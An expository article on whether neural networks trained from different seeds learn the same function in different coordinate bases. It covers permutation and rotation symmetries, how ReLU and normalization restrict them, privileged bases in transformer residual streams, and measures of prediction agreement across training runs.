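# Do neural networks trained on the same task learn the same function in unrelated bases?

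## What would it mean for two networks to be the same in a different basis?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. The most common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds produce different networks even when everything else is the same.

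Networks trained on the same task usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier four times from different random weights, and the four copies correctly labeled 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the validation images. Yet the twelfth neuron of a layer in one copy has no particular connection with the twelfth neuron of that layer in another. One explanation is that all four copies represent the same thing in different coordinates, as two maps of one field can use differently oriented grids. Testing this explanation first requires defining "the same" and "different coordinates".

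### Changes of coordinates

Feeding a network n inputs and recording what one layer outputs gives a matrix X with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each entry is an activation, the number one neuron outputs for one input. Together, the activations are the layer's representation of the inputs. Each row also gives the position of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes for that space. The obvious choice is the neuron basis, where each axis is the activation of one neuron, but other perpendicular axes can describe the same points. The layer's geometry is the pattern of distances between the points, or equivalently of inner products (multiply two rows entry by entry and add up the results), and it is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes.

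Changing coordinates means multiplying X by a square matrix. For a permutation, the matrix P contains only zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and each column, and XP is X with its columns in another order. For a rotation, the matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. (The standard term is orthogonal transformation, and reflections count as rotations here.) The inner products after a rotation are (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so all distances and angles stay the same. Permutation matrices also satisfy PᵀP = I, as Khosla and Williams note in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), so every permutation is a special kind of rotation. For an invertible linear map, the matrix only needs to have an inverse. It may stretch some directions more than others, which changes distances.

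A toy layer with two neurons and three images shows the difference. Each pair of numbers gives the activations of the first and second neuron.

| | Original | Permuted | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (3, 4) | (10, 0) |
| Dog | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (7, 1) | (10, 5) |
| Blank frame | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Distance cat to dog | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance cat to blank | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
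| Distance dog to blank | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 11.18 |

In the original layer, the second neuron is active only for the dog, so an investigator might well label it a dog detector. After the rotation (the rows of Q are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6)), both neurons are active for both animals, so there is no longer a dog detector, but all the distances are unchanged. The last column doubles the first neuron's activation. Each neuron still responds to the same inputs, but the distances change. The cat used to be equally far from the dog and the blank frame, and is now twice as far from the blank frame.

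Khosla and Williams draw the same contrast with tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to plot a neuron's activation against a stimulus. As a stimulus varies along one dimension, the joint activity of three neurons traces a curve through three-dimensional space. Rotating that curve keeps its shape but produces three quite different tuning curves.

### Degrees of sameness

Two networks can be "the same" in at least six senses, listed here roughly from loosest to strictest:

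1. Equal accuracy: both get the same share of test inputs right.
2. Equal outputs, or functional equivalence: both give the same output for every input in a stated set.
3. An invertible linear map turns one network's representation in some layer into the other's.
4. A rotation does so.
5. A permutation does so, meaning that the layers contain the same neurons in a different order.
6. Identical weights.

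If two networks have the same layout, identical weights imply everything above them in the list. A permutation is a rotation, and a rotation is an invertible linear map, so a match by permutation implies the two looser kinds of internal match. Equal outputs on a test set imply equal accuracy on that set. But equal outputs and matching representations in a single layer do not imply each other, so the list is not one chain of implications.

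Equal accuracy is a very weak criterion for sameness. Each of the networks that Li and colleagues trained misclassified about 41 percent of the images, so if two of them had erred on entirely different images, they would have disagreed on more than 80 percent of the set. Nobody would expect that of real networks, but equal accuracy doesn't rule it out. Functional equivalence is a much stronger criterion, but it is still relative to the stated set of inputs, since two networks could agree on every photograph in a test set and disagree on random noise.

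Two networks can compute exactly the same function even though their hidden layers (the layers between input and output) are not the same in a different basis. Suppose two networks each add three non-negative numbers, a, b and c, using two hidden neurons. In the first network the neurons hold a + b and c; in the second, they hold a and b + c. Both networks then add their two hidden numbers, so their outputs agree for every possible input. Yet no invertible linear map connects the hidden layers, because a + b and c do not determine a. For example, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) produce the same hidden values in the first network but different ones in the second. Both networks use all their hidden neurons, so the difference does not come from neurons that the output ignores.

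Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden representations but different outputs. For example, a second network could have the same hidden layer as the first but subtract c in its last step instead of adding it.

Requiring identical weights is the strictest test of sameness, and it is stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons in a layer, and rearranging their connections to match, gives an equivalent network. The first layer of their classifier has 96 neurons (strictly, channels), which can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. The resulting networks all compute the same function, but an entry-by-entry comparison of their weights would count nearly all of them as different.

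Separately trained networks do not satisfy any of the internal relations exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. To do this, they must decide which differences to ignore, and they have not agreed on which ones. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter on comparing brains and AI models, calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with competing methods and treats the question of what makes two neural systems alike as open.

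### Two claims in one question

Two layers are the same in a different basis if they share a geometry but their axes are unrelated. The shared geometry means that inputs which lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. But since the axes are unrelated, knowing what the individual neurons of one network respond to doesn't help predict what those of the other respond to.

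Either claim can fail while the other holds. In the permuted column of the table, the geometry is unchanged, but the axes are the same ones in a new order, so calling them "a different basis" would be misleading. Two networks might also arrange the inputs in different patterns and share no neurons, in which case the axes are unrelated but no rotation aligns the layers. Both claims fail in the stretched column, where the neurons match perfectly but the distances differ.

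Some of the most popular similarity scores, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), do not change when either representation is rotated. CKA compares the inner products between inputs in two representations, so a permuted copy of a layer and a rotated copy get the same score against the original. A high CKA score is therefore evidence that two representations share geometry, but not that their axes differ.

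Khosla and Williams name two positions on whether networks learn the same axes. Their "convergent basis hypothesis" is that networks trained from different initial weights arrive at similar tuning curves. Their "arbitrary basis hypothesis" is that two networks may arrive at similar representational subspaces (parts of activation space, each spanned by a group of directions), but with arbitrarily rotated coordinate axes. Their slogan for the first is "tuning matters" and for the second "geometry is all you need".

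The next layer first multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, which can absorb the inverse of any invertible change of coordinates. This suggests that the choice of basis does not matter. But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, that is, along the coordinate axes, so it could favour some bases over others.

Both hypotheses predict that independent runs converge on something, so neither fits a pair of networks with different geometries. Intermediate cases are also possible, since axes can line up better than chance and still fall far short of a one-to-one match. Published summaries differ in emphasis, with Khosla and Williams reporting alignment above chance and Li and colleagues stressing that networks share subspaces but not the specific basis vectors within them.

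Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, want to know whether an explanation of one network holds for the next. If neurons recur across seeds, a catalogue of what each neuron does also applies to a new training run. If only the geometry recurs, the explanation has to use terms that a rotation doesn't change. If not even the geometry recurs, researchers may have to start afresh with every network.

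### Where the question came from

An early version of the problem came from the philosophy of mind. In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that two activation patterns in a neural network mean similar things when they lie close together in its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this view, which they called state-space semantics, in 1992. They objected that closeness makes sense within a single space, but it is unclear when two people, or two networks, have the same space. The spaces would at least need the same dimensions, and deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. The difficulty is worse if the networks have different numbers of neurons, as brains presumably do.

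Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that if what matters is how the points lie relative to one another, one can compare the distances between them without matching the networks' dimensions. Their procedure takes a network's hidden-layer activations for m stimuli and computes the Euclidean distance between every pair, which gives m(m − 1)/2 numbers. A second network, run on the same stimuli, gives a list of the same length however many neurons it has. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space doesn't change the distances, and the correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

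Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples were readings of light intensity at various wavelengths, encoded in four ways that they likened to the sense organs of four species. Three encodings (decimal, binary, and a "gaussian" code that spreads each value over five input units) were based on the readings themselves. The fourth, "sequential", numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and used the three digits as input. Because the samples were sorted by colour, the number carried some information about the category. For each encoding, five networks, each with three hidden neurons, learned the task.

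Networks that shared an encoding and differed only in their starting weights had distance correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the decimal, binary and gaussian encodings still exceeded 0.8, and those with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, the hidden layer had one to ten neurons, and the networks with one or two failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each of the two encodings tested.

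These are high numbers, but some of the agreement was there before training began. The distance correlation was nearly 1 between the decimal and gaussian inputs, and about 0.6 between the binary inputs and each of the other two. The labels probably account for more of the agreement. Any network that groups five colours into five clusters will have short distances within a colour and long ones between colours, so two such networks will correlate well even if they arrange the shades within each cluster differently. However, the hidden layers did not simply copy the inputs, since their correlation with the decimal inputs averaged only 0.232 in the second experiment.

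In the second experiment, networks trained on the decimal encoding and networks trained on the sequential one learned the same five labels, but the correlation between the two groups was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely due to shorter training. They may be right, but as it stands, the result is an early example of networks learning the same task with different geometries.

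Churchland took up the work in 1998, and a longer version followed in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the work answers Fodor and Lepore's objection about networks of different structure, since there is now a well-defined way to compare them, but not their other objection, that similarity alone seems unable to determine what a thought refers to or when a sentence is true. Calvo Garzón later objected that two people know such different things about their grandmothers that the measured similarity of their grandmother concepts would have to be very low.

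Neuroscientists faced the same problem when testing computational models against brain recordings. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the difficulty of deciding which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of brain tissue. Their method avoids this matching problem because it also compares the geometry of responses and leaves out the axes. For the same reason, the colour experiment tests only whether the networks share a geometry. Its correlations would have been just as high if every network had the same three hidden neurons, or if no two networks had a neuron in common.

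## Which changes of basis leave a network's function unchanged?

Whether a layer's basis can be changed without changing the network's function depends on what the network does to the activations next. In some layers of a trained network, adjusting the neighbouring weights can compensate for the change and keep the outputs exactly the same. Different bases then fit the training examples equally well, so two training runs could easily end up with different ones. In other layers, no adjustment can compensate, and the computation depends on the choice of axes.

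### Layers without a nonlinear rule

A network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity between them computes f(x) = W₂W₁x for an input column vector x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to AW₁x but leaves the function unchanged, because W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give this example with a rotation in place of A, and point out that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature without affecting the outputs.

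Suppose the network predicts house prices, and its two hidden neurons hold the floor area and the age of the house. With a suitable A, they would instead hold the sum and the difference of those numbers, and every predicted price would stay the same. No single neuron would hold the age anymore, just as no single neuron detected dogs after the rotation.

### What a ReLU rules out

A ReLU between the two matrices changes this. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we rotate their values by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate them back afterwards. The rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), so (0, 1) becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, which leaves (0, 0.71), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5). Without the rotations, the ReLU would have left (0, 1) unchanged. The activation (1, 0) still returns as (1, 0), because the rotation sends it to (0.71,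 0.71), which has no negative values for the ReLU to replace.

Using a matrix other than the reverse rotation in the next layer can't repair the damage either, because the rotation and ReLU can make different activations identical. For example, the rotation turns the activations (0, 2) and (1, 1) into (−1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and the ReLU then maps both to (0, 1.41). The original network could produce different outputs for these two activations, but no later layer in the rotated network can separate them.

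Which changes of basis does a ReLU let through? Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define them as the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z. In words, changing coordinates before the ReLU must have the same effect as some linear change after it. Three choices of z are enough to find all such matrices:

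1. Let z have a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The ReLU leaves z alone, so column j of B must equal column j of A with any negative entries set to zero.
2. Let z have a −1 in position j instead. Now ReLU(z) is all zeros, so the left side must be zero too. That is only possible if column j of A has no negative entries, and it follows that B = A.
3. Let z have a 1 in position j and −c in position k, for some positive c. The ReLU removes the −c, so the right side is the same as in step 1. Row i of the equation then reads max(0, aᵢⱼ − c·aᵢₖ) = aᵢⱼ. If aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ were both positive, the left side would be smaller than the right, so no row of A can have two positive entries.

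An invertible matrix has no all-zero rows or columns, so A must have exactly one positive entry in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies each one by a positive number. Applying it before the ReLU gives the same result as applying it after, because the same ReLU is applied to every neuron and ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c. The network's function therefore stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the sum) are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c.

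These changes do not fit well with the idea of "same geometry, different basis". In the earlier table of cats and dogs, a ReLU layer allows the permuted and stretched columns for every input, but not the rotated column. So the exact symmetries of a ReLU layer can change its geometry but cannot mix its axes.

Other rules give slightly different answers, as Godfrey and colleagues worked out:

| Rule applied to each neuron | Changes of basis that pass through |
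|---|---|
| None | Any invertible map |
| ReLU | Permutations combined with positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative sums instead of removing them) | The same as for ReLU |
| Sigmoid (squeezes any sum into the range 0 to 1) | Permutations only |
| Bell curve | Permutations combined with sign flips |

*Relative Representations* (2024) adds that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, also allows only a permutation combined with a rescaling of individual neurons. None of these nonlinear rules permits a general rotation. Researchers say a layer that uses one has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or training singles out certain axes, which carry meaning that an arbitrary rotation would destroy.

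Training can also break a symmetry of the function. Godfrey and colleagues mention weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Two networks that differ only by rescaling compute the same function but can have different penalties, so weight decay pushes training toward some scales over others.

### Hidden symmetries

The changes of basis derived above can be applied to a whole layer without changing the network's function, whatever the weights are. A particular network may allow additional changes, and mathematicians have tried to determine when.

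A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at folds. A fold appears wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. Folds from first-layer neurons are straight, while those from later layers bend where they cross an earlier neuron's fold. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that the folds determine the weights, up to permutation and positive rescaling of the neurons, for almost all networks that meet two conditions. Neighbouring regions with different patterns of active neurons must belong to different flat pieces, and the folds of any two connected neurons must cross. Their algorithm, which uses only the network's outputs on selected inputs, recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

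Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks with one output whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture includes at least one network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and positive rescaling, if some degenerate networks are excluded from the comparison. So no other symmetry holds for all networks of that architecture, but the result does not rule out extra symmetries in particular networks, including typical trained ones.

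These theorems are consistent with the earlier example of two networks that add a, b and c, one through the hidden values a + b and c, the other through a and b + c. That example allowed only non-negative inputs, so no ReLU ever switches and there are no folds to examine. When negative inputs are allowed and the hidden neurons are ReLUs, the two networks compute different functions. For the input (1, −1, 0), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

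Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, looked for the extra symmetries and described four ways in which they arise:

- A neuron is never active, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them doesn't matter.
- A later ReLU zeroes out differences that earlier layers had created, along with the effect of the weights that created them.
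- All of a layer's activations lie in a flat subspace, so a neuron in the next layer can change how it would respond to points outside it.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of starting weights for each of several small network layouts. For each network, they counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function. A network that reaches the theoretical maximum shows no sign of hidden symmetries. At depth 4, 25 percent of networks reached it at width 5, 48 percent at width 10 and 66 percent at width 15. At depth 6, only 1, 3 and 5 percent did. The number of inputs grew with the width in this experiment, and when they held it at five, extra width no longer raised the share. All these networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages don't carry over to trained image classifiers.

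Hidden symmetries therefore seem to be common, at least in deep and narrow networks. But they offer little freedom to choose a basis, because none of the four cases on the list rotates a layer that the network is using. In the first, second and fourth cases, the weights change while every neuron's activation stays the same for every input. In the third, activations can change, but only where a later layer discards the difference.

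Spare neurons allow larger changes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two that preserve the function exactly. The first duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so that neuron counts twice in the squared distances between inputs. The second adds neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which can add almost any pattern of distances. A layer's geometry can therefore change a great deal while the network's outputs stay the same.

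### Rotating a trained layer

The ReLU argument concerns all possible inputs, but an image classifier only has to handle images. If a rotation destroyed only information the later layers didn't need, those layers might adapt and work nearly as well as before.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a Myrtle-CNN, a small image classifier. They had trained it to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. They then repeated this layer by layer through the network, keeping the earlier layers frozen.

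Retraining did not undo the rotations. The error rose substantially, and it rose more when later layers were rotated. Freezing the same layers at random starting weights, as a comparison, raised the error by a similar amount, so a trained layer in a randomly rotated basis was about as useful to the rest of the network as an untrained layer. Rotating and freezing a single layer at a time also raised the error significantly, again more so in the deeper layers. The first few layers tolerated rotation relatively well. This is consistent with earlier work, which found that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network with little loss of performance.

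An earlier experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that imperfect retraining alone does not explain the harm from rotating a layer. They took a Myrtle-CNN with a baseline accuracy of about 87 percent and applied either a random rotation or a random permutation with random positive rescaling to a layer. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Over ten trials with different seeds, the permutation and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than the rotation did. The next weight matrix can exactly reverse the permutation and rescaling, but not the rotation.

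A trained ReLU layer works better in some bases than in others. There may still be many good bases for the same task, and Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds did not all learn the same one.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the neuron axes are easier for people to interpret than other directions. They used network dissection, which counts the neurons that respond to a recognizable concept from a fixed list. In a ResNet-50, an image classifier, the count fell when they rotated the activations away from the neuron axes. It did not fall in a version trained without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, another image classifier with no ReLU at that point. These results are consistent with the ReLU making the neuron axes interpretable. However, the two models without it had far fewer interpretable units in any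 basis, so a rotation could not lower their counts by as much.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have a large component that resembles the linear network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each block multiplies the list by a weight matrix, performs some nonlinear computation, multiplies the result by another weight matrix, and adds the output to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The nonlinear computation happens inside the blocks, so no ReLU or similar rule acts on the coordinates of the stream itself.

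One operation, normalization, does act on the stream directly. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the list by its overall size before a block reads it. A rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after. Stretching some directions changes the size by different amounts for different tokens, so, as *DOTResize* (2025) notes, rotations pass through RMSNorm but invertible maps in general do not.

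Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can build any rotation Q into the weights of a transformer with RMSNorm and get an equivalent network. Here each token's list is a row of a matrix X again, and the proof follows the stream from start to finish:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first lists of numbers, by Q. The stream now starts as XQ instead of X.
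2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ. Because QQᵀ = I, the two cancel, and the nonlinear part of each block receives the same numbers as before.
3. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q. If a block used to add Z, it now adds ZQ, and XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q, so the whole stream stays rotated by Q.
4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, by Qᵀ. The predictions are the same as before.

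All blocks have to share one rotation in this construction, since they all add to the same total.

Some transformers instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Arbitrary rotations therefore do not pass through LayerNorm. But subtracting the average is linear, and Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move it into the preceding weight matrix and LayerNorm's learned scales, one per coordinate, into the following one. The result is an equivalent network with RMSNorm, which one can rotate freely.

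Engineers already use this freedom. The SliceGPT method rotates the stream so that most of its variation falls on some of the axes, then deletes the others. The language models LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99 percent of their original performance on a set of tasks after the method removed up to 25 percent of their parameters, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90 percent. The drop in performance comes from the deletion, since the rotation alone doesn't change the network's function. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large activations, so that a model can run with numbers stored in four bits.

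### Special axes in trained transformers

Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. These large activations are puzzling because, if every rotation of the stream gives an equally good network, we would expect training to arrive at an arbitrary rotation. A typical feature would then spread over all d coordinates and contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each.

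Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same thing in a language model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them produced extreme values. As a more general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how often values fall far from their average. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a bell curve, so a token's activations should have a kurtosis of about 3 in an arbitrary basis. They measured values far above 3, but when they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

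They then tested possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm depends on the basis, so they replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale. The model performed just as well, and the extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model by changing its weights, as in the SliceGPT proof, its loss (prediction error) changed from about 3.02 by much less than the difference between seeds.

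Next they trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, all the blocks worked in one shared basis, while the stream between them used another. In the other, every read and write step had its own rotation. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the model with the shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the basis the blocks used. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained there. The effect seems to build up when many layers work in the same coordinates.

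This left the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights to reduce errors. Most language models have been trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's own gradient (the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest). This makes Adam sensitive to the choice of axes. Its first step is the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (5, 0), that step is proportional to (1, 0) and runs along the gradient. In rotated coordinates the same gradient might be (3, 4), and the step would be proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) always steps in proportion to the gradient, so it would take the same step in both coordinate systems. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause, but they had not tested it and said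 that another mechanism might be involved.

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the missing test and reported it in a forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients without depending on the axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. It climbed above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero throughout with SGD. The result is strong evidence for that model, though Caples and Neuhaus go further and call it conclusive. They tested only one small model, and the runs differed in more than the optimizer, because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

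Muon, a newer optimizer, offers another way to test whether Adam causes the special axes in the stream. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the choice for pretraining GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts a whole weight matrix at once, roughly by multiplying the averaged gradient M by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), rather than scaling each weight separately. If M becomes QM, the update is also multiplied by Q, so this step has no preferred axes. If Adam causes them, the axes should be weaker in models trained with Muon. Some could remain, because engineers typically still use Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the stream.

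Adam doesn't determine which coordinates develop extreme values, because it updates all of them by the same rule. Reordering the coordinates at the start of training would only reorder the result, so two runs could both develop extreme values, but in different coordinates.

The allowed changes of basis therefore differ between parts of a transformer. The architecture allows any rotation of the residual stream, and any special axes there come from training. Inside the blocks, an activation function such as GELU acts on each hidden neuron separately, which rules out general rotations and leaves only reordering and perhaps rescaling. Two networks could have residual streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation and still have hidden neurons that match one to one.

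## Do separately trained networks compute the same function?

If two separately trained networks differed only by a change of basis that preserves the function, they would give the same output for every input, including the ones they get wrong. Researchers can test this by comparing the networks' outputs, without looking inside them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. But accurate networks agree on most inputs even if their errors are independent. Suppose two networks with independent errors sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each is right 90 percent of the time. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the photographs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. With only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 82 percent.

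With more than two classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gives the general baseline for this case. If two networks with accuracy a choose among C classes and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction 2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1) of inputs. The first term covers inputs that only one network gets right, and the second covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. With ten classes and 90 percent accuracy, the networks would disagree on 18.9 percent of inputs.

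Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for accuracy. It starts from the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected from independent errors, and divides by the largest possible excess:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two cat-and-dog networks were both right or both wrong on 91 percent of the photographs, k would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. k is 0 when the networks' errors are independent and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same inputs.

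*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of this score. Networks that fail on the same questions get a perfect score even if they never choose the same wrong answer. The score also ignores confidence, so a network that gives two options 49 and 51 percent counts as fully disagreeing with one that gives them 51 and 49. The paper's alternative, CAPA, keeps the formula but replaces the observed share with the probability that the two networks would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. A network can therefore score below 1 against an exact copy of itself, since two samples from a 50–50 split match only half the time.

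Researchers can also count how often the networks give the same wrong answer on inputs that both get wrong. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.

All these measures use only the networks' final answers, so they cannot show whether two networks represent their inputs the same way. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another to test whether the late layers can use the other network's internal representations to perform the task.

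### Agreement on familiar inputs

In 2019, Fort and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 from several random starts, reaching accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 percent. The weights of separately trained networks were almost perpendicular to each other. Since reordering neurons can also make weights look unrelated, the researchers compared predicted labels too. Networks from different starts disagreed far more than snapshots from a single run, which mostly agreed. The researchers could also connect two trained networks by a path through weight space. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predictions changed.

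Fort and colleagues concluded that networks trained from different initializations learn different functions. They argued that ensembles, which average the predictions of several runs, work so well because these functions make partly different mistakes. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives this explanation.

But the runs disagreed less than networks with independent errors would have. Two other studies allow a numerical comparison. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 50 times. It also fine-tuned a larger pretrained classifier, BiT, 30 times; fine-tuning continues a network's training on a narrower task. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019)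 fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The last column below applies the baseline formula to the average accuracies.

| Networks and task | Average accuracy | Observed disagreement | Disagreement with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 42% |
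| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 26% |
| BERT, MNLI | about 84% | 6.9% | 28% |

The BiT and BERT runs started from shared pretrained weights, which probably raised their agreement. The ResNet-50 runs did not, yet they still disagreed less than half as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Much of this agreement arises because some inputs are hard for every run and others are easy for every run. Of the 9,815 MNLI examples that McCoy and colleagues used for testing, all 100 copies of BERT got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 are arguably mislabeled, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. For image classifiers, *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports that a measure of how difficult an image is for a network was highly consistent across seeds and across similar architectures.

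Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, studied the remaining inputs, on which runs differ, by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Of these networks, 36.2 percent classified one test image correctly, 60.7 percent classified another correctly, and 21.83 percent classified both correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, the last figure would be 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97 percent, so success on one image was almost unrelated to success on the other. It is as if each run tossed a separate biased coin for each image, with the same biases in every run. Because runs share these biases, two runs agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

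The coin model gives an estimate of how often two runs differ in correctness. If a share e of runs gets an image wrong, exactly one of two runs gets it right with probability 2e(1 − e). Under the model, the variance of test accuracy across runs is the average of e(1 − e) divided by the number of images. For 10,000 images, the predicted standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points (Jordan measured 0.149) implies an average e(1 − e) of 0.021, so two runs differ in correctness on about 4.2 percent of the images. If errors were independent, two runs with Jordan's average accuracy of 94.42 percent would differ on 10.5 percent, so the error consistency is about 0.6.

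These differences hardly affect overall quality. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half was only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. He estimated that the accuracy of different runs over all images of the same kind, not just this test set, has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A seed that scores unusually well on a test set therefore does so mostly by chance. One exception was a large version of BERT, whose fine-tuning was unstable and produced networks that really did differ in quality.

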